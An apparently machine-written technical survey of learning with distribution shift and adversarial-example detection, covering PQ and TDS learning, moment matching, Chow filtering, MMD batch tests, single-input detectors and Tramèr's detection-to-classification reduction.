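Kalai and Kanade proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a PQ learner can be built from an algorithm for an easier task, called reliable learning. The data may again be contradictory, but the algorithm must return a rule that almost never makes one kind of error, giving label 1 to an input labelled 0. The rule may miss only slightly more of the inputs labelled 1 than the best rule in the class that never makes that error. The same requirement applies to a spam filter that must not block legitimate mail. The algorithm must also work with the two labels swapped.

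Their PQ learner, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner as follows:

1. Fit a classifier c to the labelled training data.
2. Consider only inputs that c labels 0. Build a data set that is half training inputs with their true labels and half test inputs, all labelled 1.
3. Run the reliable learner on this data set, and abstain on every input to which its rule gives label 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining test inputs until the rule catches few of them.
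5. Do the same, with the labels swapped, for inputs that c labels 1.

The rule in step 3 gives label 1 to very few honest inputs, so the learner rarely abstains on them. The true rule never gives label 1 to an input labelled 0 in this data set, and it gives label 1 to exactly the test inputs that c gets wrong. So while many such errors remain, the reliable learner must find a rule that removes a sizeable share of the test inputs. For ε = 0.1, the removal takes at most about 46 rounds per label.

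The split by label is necessary. Suppose the class consists of linear rules in the plane whose boundaries pass through the origin. P produces only two opposite points, u and −u, while Q also produces v and −v. The learner should abstain on v and −v, but every rule gives opposite points opposite labels, so none can separate v and −v from u and −u. Among the inputs that c labels 0, only one point from each pair remains, and a rule can separate those two points.

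Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse. They build a reliable learner by giving a PQ learner the inputs labelled 0 as training data and those labelled 1 as unlabelled test inputs. The best rule that never mislabels a 0 fits this training data perfectly, so it can serve as the true rule. The final rule outputs 0 where the PQ learner outputs 0, and 1 where it outputs 1 or abstains. PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

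### Why conjunctions are hard

A conjunction gives label 1 if certain bits have required values, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0". An ordinary learner finds one easily by starting with every possible requirement and deleting any that an input with label 1 violates. But a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would solve the problem of learning DNF formulas, which Valiant posed in 1984. A DNF formula gives label 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does.

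Suppose a DNF formula (an OR of conjunctions) has 20 conjunctions. None of them gives label 1 to an input labelled 0, and at least one covers at least a twentieth of the inputs labelled 1. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a rule almost as good as that one. Such a rule is only slightly better than guessing, but boosting, a standard method, would combine many of them into an accurate classifier. The fastest known algorithm for learning DNF formulas on n bits takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, or 2^100 for a million bits, ignoring constants in the exponent. According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), nobody has improved on it in over two decades.

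PQ learning can still be easier than learning with arbitrary label errors. A parity rule, for example, labels an input 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd. If 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0, then their bitwise sum, 1010, must have label 1. A PQ learner can work out the label of every input that is a sum of training inputs and abstain on the rest. If some labels are wrong, no fast method is known, and several cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty.

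### Rejecting whole distributions is no easier

A TDS learner may reject all of Q at once, but if it must work for every P, its task is no easier than a PQ learner's. Klivans and colleagues proved this in May 2026 by converting any such TDS learner into a PQ learner that takes only polynomially longer.

If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its classifier on every input. If it rejects, the rejection provides a weak test for single inputs. Suppose the TDS learner takes batches of 1,000 test inputs, and the inputs in a batch from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q. The probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.003 in total, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.000003 on average. When the other 999 inputs are fixed at suitable values and a new input x takes the remaining place, the learner's output is a test of x alone, although it is barely better than guessing.

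Standard boosting would strengthen the test by repeatedly reweighting the inputs and building a new weak test. But the TDS learner may accept a reweighted distribution, and its classifier is then accurate only for the reweighted test inputs. Klivans and colleagues instead send each input through a grid of nodes, where weak tests push inputs from P to the right and inputs from Q to the left. Paths with the same number of steps to the right meet at the same node, which keeps the grid small enough. The learner handles each node according to the inputs that reach it:

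- If few training inputs reach it, the learner abstains there, which affects few honest inputs.
- If few test inputs reach it, the learner may give any answer, because errors there are rare.
- If enough of both reach it and the TDS learner usually accepts them, the PQ learner uses the resulting classifier there.
- Otherwise, the rejection provides a new weak test, which sends the inputs on to the next level.

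The learner can stop after about m² · log(1/ε) levels, where m is the number of samples the TDS learner uses, because by then the nodes on the left contain few training inputs and the nodes on the right contain few test inputs. The construction takes polynomial time, but for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 it needs about 4.6 million levels and ten trillion nodes, ignoring constants, which makes it far too slow to use.

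Because of the equivalence, hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. For linear rules and arbitrary P, TDS learning to error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε linear rules, which gives label 1 only where all of them do. As of May 2026, it was not known whether an intersection of even two linear rules can be learned in polynomial time. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a label of 0 means that at least one of the two rules gives 0, but doesn't show which. The standard method represents the intersection by the sign of a polynomial, whose degree may have to grow in proportion to n. Keeping all inputs at some distance from the boundary doesn't make TDS learning easy, since conjunctions on bit strings are linear rules with such a margin.

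The proof that PQ and TDS learning are equivalent fails if the learner works only for one particular distribution P. For example, if P is Gaussian, the inputs that reach a node are no longer Gaussian, so a learner designed for Gaussian data has no guarantee on them. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether PQ and TDS learning remain equally hard in such cases.

Reliable learning can take much less time than PQ or TDS learning. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) study intersections of k linear rules on inputs with n coordinates in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*. With Gaussian data, reliable learning in one direction takes time n to a power of order log(k/ε), while PQ and TDS learning need a power of order 1/ε², even for k = 2. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, these powers are about 3 and 100, ignoring constants. The lower bound for PQ and TDS learning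 covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent and moment matching do.

### Moment matching and sandwiching polynomials

If P has a convenient known form, a TDS learner can compare moments. The time this takes depends mainly on the degree of the moments. For inputs with 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and 47 trillion up to degree 10. The necessary degree depends on how small the average gap on P can be between two polynomials, one that lies below the true rule everywhere and one that lies above it. Researchers call these sandwiching polynomials.

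For example, suppose P is a standard Gaussian and the true rule gives label 1 if the first coordinate, x, is at least 5. Then the rule lies between 0 and x²/25 everywhere. The average of x² is 1 under P, so the average of x²/25 is 0.04. If the test inputs have the same average of x², at most 4% of them can have label 1, however else Q differs from P. Matching the fourth moment as well lowers the limit to 3/625, or about 0.5%.

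For linear rules and Gaussian P, moment matching alone takes time n to a power of about 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01. In their 2023 paper, Klivans and colleagues reduced the power to order log(1/ε), or about 4.6 before constants, if some linear rule fits all the labels. Their learner treats two cases differently:

- If the training labels include both 0 and 1, the learner locates the boundary very precisely and then checks the disagreement region.
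- If all training labels are the same, the boundary is probably far from the centre, in an unknown direction. The learner then matches moments, as in the example, to confirm that few test inputs lie beyond the boundary, and gives every input the common label.

The bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues rules out a similar saving for intersections of two linear rules, at least for statistical query algorithms. Some classes also remain hard for TDS learning even when P is convenient. On uniform bits, ordinary learning of monotone rules, whose label never falls when a bit rises, takes about 2^√n steps, but Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning takes about 2^n, again ignoring constants in the exponents.

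TDS learning takes more computation when no linear rule fits the labels. Stavropoulos proved in November 2026 that statistical query algorithms then need time n to a power of order 1/ε, under a stricter definition of TDS learning. This definition requires that, for every rule in the class, the learner's classifier disagrees with the rule on the test inputs only slightly more often than the rule errs in training. A learner can aim for this without test labels. The older definition is more lenient and permits about three times the lowest error of any rule, even if P and Q are identical.

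### Iterative Chow filtering

Moment matching gives one verdict on the whole of Q. PQ learners for structured P can filter out individual inputs, but until 2026 they needed sandwiching polynomials whose average squared gap is small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* requires only a small average gap, which polynomials of much lower degree can achieve for some classes. The method takes its name from Chow parameters, which are moments weighted by a classifier's answers. It works as follows:

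1. Fit a classifier h to the training data with polynomial regression.
2. Among the inputs that h labels 1, search for a low-degree polynomial that is large on average over the accepted test inputs but close to 0 on average over the training inputs. Do the same for the inputs that h labels 0.
3. Find a cut-off that a share of the accepted test inputs exceeds at least R times as often as the training inputs do, and abstain on everything above it.
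4. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Suppose P is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and an attacker sets a tenth of the test inputs to 6. The average of x² then rises from 1 to 4.5. Discarding inputs with |x| > 5 removes all the attacker's inputs and fewer than one in a million of those drawn from P.

The learner only has to ensure that nothing the polynomials can detect is much more than R times as common in the accepted test inputs as in P, so the accepted inputs don't have to match P exactly. For example, if P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1, the learner has to accept nearly all of Q, since abstaining there would affect half of P. With R = 20, it abstains on at most about 5% of P, but small training errors can also grow twentyfold. If the best rule mislabels 0.1% of the training inputs and none of the test inputs, the learner's error can reach about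 4%, plus ε.

The table gives running times for a fixed error and abstention rate, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Log-concave distributions are single-peaked and include the Gaussian.

| Rules | P | Earlier PQ learners | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform bits | n^√s | n^(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and fixed depth | uniform bits | n^√s, formulas only | n to a power of log s |
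| Signs of quadratic polynomials | uniform bits | 2^n | polynomial in n |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear rules | log-concave | none | polynomial in n |

For DNF formulas of size s = 10,000, the exponent √s is 100 and the exponent log² s is about 85. The improvement therefore matters only for much larger formulas, and neither running time is practical. But the result narrows the gap between TDS and PQ learners. Klivans and colleagues had named fixed-depth circuits as a class with an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner.

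### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks that predict a number instead of a label. The algorithm describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs from P and Q, measured by a function called a kernel. It fits a weighted sum of these similarities to the training data. Then it takes fresh inputs and uses one eigenvalue calculation to check, for all possible weighted sums at once, whether any has a noticeably larger average square on Q than on P.

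The check works because a weighted sum also approximates the network that does best on both distributions, even though the learner can't identify that network without test labels. The difference between that sum and the fitted one is also a weighted sum, so if the difference is small on P and the check passes, it is small on Q too.

For networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units and inputs of limited length, the running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates and in 1/ε. For a single ReLU, a unit that outputs 0 for negative values and leaves others unchanged, the running time grows as 2^(1/ε). For deeper networks with general units, it grows as 2 raised to the power of about k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2^40,000 steps, ignoring constants, so the guarantee does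 not extend to the deep networks in use today.

### Asking for labels of chosen points

Klivans and colleagues showed in 2026 that a PQ learner can handle linear rules in polynomial time for any P and Q if it is allowed to choose points and ask for their labels before the test inputs arrive.

Suppose the boundary passes through the centre and the labels are 1 and −1. The learner queries the labels of many random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. The average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The learner then classifies only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty can't change their label.

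An arbitrary P could put almost every input close to the boundary, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates followed by scaling each input to length 1. This spreads the inputs so evenly that at least one in 4n is far enough from any linear boundary. If most inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the learner works there instead. It finds a classifier for the inputs far from the boundary, sets those inputs aside and repeats on the rest. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 2,100 rounds leave at most 0.5% of the training inputs without an answer.

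With high probability, every answer this learner gives is correct, regardless of Q, so the guarantee covers even an attacker who designs inputs one at a time after studying the finished model. But the labels are hard to get. With the constants in the proof, the learner requests more than 700 million labels per round when n = 100, and the points may lie anywhere in space. If the inputs were images, many of these points would look like static, and nobody could say what their true labels were.

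### Assumptions about the honest distribution

Apart from special cases such as parities and the method with label queries, the efficient algorithms restrict P but not the test inputs. Moment matching typically uses a Gaussian or uniform P, while iterative Chow filtering needs P to be hypercontractive, meaning that extremely rare inputs can't account for most of a low-degree polynomial's average size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume either inputs of limited length that meet a similar condition, or a distribution in which extreme values are very rare. They also need a limit on the size of the true test values, which the learner never sees.

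Some of these assumptions affect only completeness. For neural networks on inputs of limited length, hypercontractivity ensures that honest test inputs pass the check. Without hypercontractivity, the learner may reject honest data, but the error guarantee still holds when it accepts. For moment matching, the form of P also affects soundness, because polynomials that enclose a rule tightly under a Gaussian may leave a wide gap under another distribution.

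Confirming that P is exactly Gaussian would take too many samples, but a learner can sometimes test only the properties that its proof uses. For linear rules with a boundary through the centre, Klivans and colleagues explain how existing tests could replace the assumption about P. The learner would then accept whenever P and Q belong to suitable log-concave families, even if the two differ. For general linear rules, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* describes a testable learner for Gaussian data that uses label queries. Its running time is n to a power of order 1/ε², plus a term independent of n. However, testable learners do not cover a shift between training and test data.

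The testable learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues tolerates larger departures from a Gaussian. It must accept any distribution under which events that are rare for a Gaussian remain fairly rare. For example, a Gaussian shifted by a distance of 1 qualifies, because an event with probability one in a million under the original has probability at most about 0.16% after the shift. Photographs may not meet even this looser condition. If they fail the test, the learner rejects the training data, and the defender has no classifier for any batch.

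## Whether attacks in practice leave the data distribution

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian or any other convenient known distribution, so most of the efficient algorithms aren't guaranteed to work on them. Researchers have instead altered inputs themselves and tried to distinguish the altered inputs from unaltered ones. These experiments measure how detectable particular attacks are, not how often real attackers use them.

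### The maximum mean discrepancy

Most tests on batches use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of functions under two distributions:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|.

This has the same form as the fooling distance, except that the functions in F can take values other than 0 and 1. For a suitable F, the maximum has a simple formula. The tester chooses a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are. Then

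MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q.

Suppose P produces 0 and 1 equally often, an attacker sends only 1, and the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0.2 for different ones. The average similarity is 0.6 between two inputs drawn from P, 1 between two of the attacker's, and 0.6 between one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the second source also drew its inputs from P, MMD² would be 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.

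An MMD estimated from samples is rarely exactly 0, even for an honest batch. The tester therefore pools the honest sample and the batch, splits the inputs at random into two new groups, and computes the MMD again. It repeats this many times and rejects the batch if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recomputed values. An honest batch then has at most about a 5% chance of rejection, which gives the test completeness.

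### First results on batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that altered inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. This argument doesn't establish how many inputs a test needs to detect the difference, so they measured that on three data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits), DREBIN (Android apps, described by features such as the permissions they request) and MicroRNA (blood measurements from people with and without breast cancer).

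The test used a Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. The table gives the batch size at which the test rejected batches containing only altered inputs in all 200 repetitions.

| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | MicroRNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every feature | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Larger change to a few features | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | not tested |
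| Attack on a decision tree | more than 500 | 50 | 50 |

The attack on the decision tree changed only about one pixel per digit, and the MMD between its images and the training data was 0.10, the same as for unaltered images. Changing every pixel raised the MMD to as much as 0.60. Some of the DREBIN results are less impressive than they look, because two of the attacks produced fractions. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, so a defender could spot the fractions without a statistical test.

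A large MMD can also occur without an attack. Blurring the digits gave an MMD of 1.02, higher than the value for any of the attacks. The test therefore checks whether the batch came from P (the source claim), not whether the model makes few errors on it (the error claim).

### Why the test failed on photographs

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried the same test on images from a stronger attack. Although the attack was not designed to evade detection, the test missed it with batches of 100 images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the test failed even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect such attacks without significant changes.

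Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and traced it to three faults:

- The kernel compared raw pixels, and two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
- The shuffling assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent. An attacker who makes four versions of the same photograph breaks this assumption, and the test's false-alarm rate is then no longer reliable.

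Their revised test compares the features that the classifier computes just before it assigns a label. It tunes the kernel on part of the batch, tests the rest, and replaces the shuffling with a method that allows for dependent inputs. They tried it on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet, mostly with batches of 500. It detected each of the six kinds of attack more often than the earlier tests, and it rejected about 5% of clean batches from the last two data sets.

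The first result is not evidence for the fourth view, which concerns attacks that defeat every distinguisher of a given size. A failed test shows only that one set of distinguishers is too weak. Here, a respected test did not separate 10,000 altered photographs from unaltered ones, but a classifier's own features were enough to tell them apart.

Because the revised test tunes its kernel after the batch arrives, an attacker cannot know the final kernel in advance. Gao and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who targets a version with a fixed kernel. Every image from the ordinary attack fooled the classifier, but only 61% did when the attacker also tried to evade the fixed-kernel test. The revised test still detected these batches. One drawback is that the tuning in these experiments used 500 images from the suspicious source before the test began.

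### Small batches and informed attackers

An attacker may do its damage before 500 inputs have arrived. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested batches of 10 to 50 photographs from CIFAR-10. Their test replaces the MMD of the features with two other measurements:

- Spread: how much the features vary within the batch, compared with honest images.
- Stability: how the features of each image respond when the tester adds random noise to it.

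Altered images often lie close to a boundary between two labels, so noise tends to disturb their features differently from those of unaltered images. The test combines both measurements into one number and sets the limit by shuffling.

The table gives the share of batches that each test rejected. Every image in every batch was altered, by up to 4 of 255 levels in each pixel value. The informed attacker knew which measurement the test used and tried to keep it low.

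| Test | Attacker | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | unaware | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| Combined test | unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread alone | informed | 19% | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Stability alone | informed | 39% | 71% | 77% | 91% |
| Combined test | informed | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

An informed attacker can hide the unusual spread quite well but has more trouble hiding the instability while still fooling the classifier. Larger batches helped every test, because a difference too small to detect in ten images can be detected in fifty.

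The combined test did much worse against a second informed attack, which searched for the smallest change that would fool both the classifier and the test. The test rejected only 45% of batches of 50 images. The attack ran for a fixed number of steps, so running it longer might lower that figure further.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level, but their guarantee about attacks is much weaker. They show that the test eventually detects a fixed source that changes the spread or the stability, if the samples keep growing. They don't show how many inputs are enough, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who leaves both measurements unchanged. It also doesn't limit the model's errors on an accepted batch. Rejectron's guarantee does, but only if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class, which nobody can establish for photographs.

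### Attacks diluted with honest inputs

An attacker on a shared service controls only some of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues mixed altered photographs with honest ones, this time allowing changes of up to 8 levels. The combined test rejected the following shares of batches:

| Share of altered inputs | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 96% |
| 5% | 27% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% | 11% |
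| 1% | 9% | 7% |

When 1% of the images in a batch are altered, the rejection rate is hardly above the 5% expected for honest batches. When 5% are altered, or 50 images in a batch of 1,000, the test still misses the attack more often than not. Larger batches may have helped so little because the honest sample stayed at 100 images, so chance variation in that sample limited the comparison. An attacker who can wait can still easily evade a batch test by sending fewer altered inputs at a time.

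The test can also react to harmless differences. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test images. Spread alone flagged 9.8% of unattacked batches from this set and stability alone flagged 7.8%, compared with an intended rate of 5%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limits so that only 1% of these batches were flagged, both measurements still detected more than 99% of the attacked batches. However, this attack was easy to detect, and a defender needs examples of harmless drift to set the limits this way.

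### Small changes are the hardest to detect

Smaller changes are harder to detect. The combined test rejected at least 98% of batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images for each of five attacks when the attackers were unaware of the test and made changes of up to 4 levels. With changes of 1 level, it rejected 22% to 81% of batches, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, it rejected 14% to 75% at 1 level.

This suggests using the first view alongside the second, because certificates work best for small changes, where the batch test is weakest, and the batch test works best for larger ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by at most 1 level moves the image by at most √3072/255 ≈ 0.22 in Euclidean distance. Smoothing methods can certify most CIFAR-10 test images against a change of this size. At 4 levels the distance can reach 0.87, and the same methods certify well under half of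 the images at radius 1.

The combination of certificates and a batch test has not been tested, though. The certificates need a smoothed classifier, and Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary ones. The combination might also miss the errors-only attacker, whom certificates don't stop. The experiments provide little evidence on whether a batch test would stop this attacker, because they used altered images. Gao and colleagues, for example, used only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

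Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured attacks on a deployed system or on a language model. Zhou and colleagues recommend running their test on a queue of recent inputs and passing suspicious batches to slower defences or human reviewers. They assume the defender runs the model and can read its internal features, which a customer who receives only labels cannot do.

### Detectors for single inputs

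A rejected batch may contain unaltered inputs, and the test doesn't identify them. Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers with an extra label for altered inputs. On MNIST, the classifier gave this label to more than 99% of images with small changes to every pixel and to 84% of images with larger changes to a few pixels. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

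Carlini and Wagner tested this detector and nine others against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know about the detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defender had trained it but not its exact settings. None of the ten withstood the fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and the remaining two helped only on simple data. Even against the attacker who didn't know about the detector, six were much less effective than their inventors had believed.

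On MNIST, the classifier with the extra label caught 98.5% of images from an unaware attacker, but a fully informed one succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger on average. The detector that held up best ran the classifier repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and checked whether its answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it forced informed attackers to make changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

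Some detectors had learned a peculiarity of the data set. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly 0, and attacks tend to change them slightly. A detector that used this difference worked on MNIST but found no difference on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows about this can evade the detector by leaving the edge pixels unchanged.

Newer detectors can fail in the same way. Zhou and colleagues applied their second informed attack to PFD, a 2025 detector that checks single images, and PFD caught none of the altered images. Their own test, which checks batches of 50 images, rejected 45% of batches under the same kind of attack. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but they fit the theory that a batch contains more evidence than any single image in it.

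These experiments are mainly relevant to the support claim, which says that a particular input could have come from P. An undetected image may still lie outside the support of P, since the attacker only had to evade one detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded more broadly that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates altered images from unaltered ones.

### Why high likelihood does not make an input typical

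A generative model of images can assign a probability, or likelihood, to each image. In 2017, Song and colleagues used such a model in a defence called PixelDefend. They found that altered images usually had a lower likelihood than unaltered ones, so they compared each new image's likelihood with those of the training images and treated an unusually low rank as a sign of an attack. PixelDefend could also make small changes to an image to raise its likelihood before it was classified.

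Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A test that rejects only low-likelihood inputs would therefore accept the house numbers.

A biased coin shows how this can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and P produces sequences of 1,000 tosses. The most likely single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10^95 times as likely as any particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails. But P practically never produces it, because its probability is still only about 10^−46. There are so many sequences with about 900 heads that almost every draw from P has between 870 and 930 heads.

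The defender could instead test for typicality and reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This catches the 1,000 heads. But an attacker can send 900 heads followed by 100 tails, which has exactly the same likelihood as an ordinary draw even though the order clearly doesn't look random. Most detectors that rely on a single score share this weakness.

One detector based on density in a classifier's feature space gave an image a high score if its features were close to those of training images with the label the classifier had chosen. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10, 80% of altered images scored higher than the originals. If the classifier mistakes an altered photograph of a dog for a cat, the photograph only needs features similar to those of the training cats to get a high score, so a more convincing mistake can raise the score.

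### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good detector can be turned into a good robust classifier, which may explain why single-input detectors have repeatedly failed. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at an honest input x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

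From such a detector, one can build a classifier that always answers and is robust up to distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input z, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search for an input within ε/2 of z that it doesn't reject, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the honest inputs are 0.2, with label 0, and 0.8, with label 1. The detector outputs 0 below 0.25, outputs 1 above 0.75 and rejects everything in between, so it is robust up to ε = 0.5. An attacker who can move an input by at most ε/2 moves 0.2 to 0.45. The detector rejects 0.45, so the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of it, from 0.20 to 0.70. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs below 0.25 and gives them all label 0, which is correct.

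The proof works for any distance measure. The detector accepts the original input x, which lies within ε/2 of z, so the search always finds an accepted input. That input is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is difficult. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels, there are about 9^3072, or 10^2931, candidates around a CIFAR-10 image. When the detector is a neural network, no known method reliably finds a candidate that the detector accepts in a reasonable time, so the result doesn't yield a practical classifier.

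Tramèr tests whether a detector's reported results are plausible by considering the robust classifier that could be built from it. This classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and there is little sign that a lack of computing power limits robust classifiers. Standard robust training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on new ones. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, the researchers probably tested the detector against weak attacks.

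For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector for CIFAR-10 in 2021 and tested it against informed attackers who could move an image by up to 4 in Euclidean distance. The underlying classifier misclassified 5% of unaltered images, and the detector rejected 20% of unaltered images and missed 19% of altered ones. Even if these failures never overlap, at least 56% of images remain safe. By the reduction, some classifier would be robust on 56% of images up to distance 2, but the best classifier known at the time was robust on only 10%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a similar breakthrough.

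Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can build a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting every input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Certificates can make this practical, since the defender can reject any input the certificate doesn't cover. Certified results fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 at the time was robust on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 levels, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8. For single inputs and a fixed distance, the first view and the detection of altered inputs are therefore nearly the same problem.

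The reduction doesn't extend to batch tests, because they accept or reject many inputs together. The reduction also requires a distance measure in which two short moves can't add up to a very long one. The usual measure for a coloured patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition.

Digital signatures fall outside the reduction for another reason. Tramèr's definition counts every input within the distance, including those no attacker could find in practice. An altered image with a forged signature may well exist close to the original, so a signature check isn't robust by this definition, even though no realistic attacker can produce the forgery. A detector that relies on the attacker's limited computing power can therefore succeed without implying that a better robust classifier exists.
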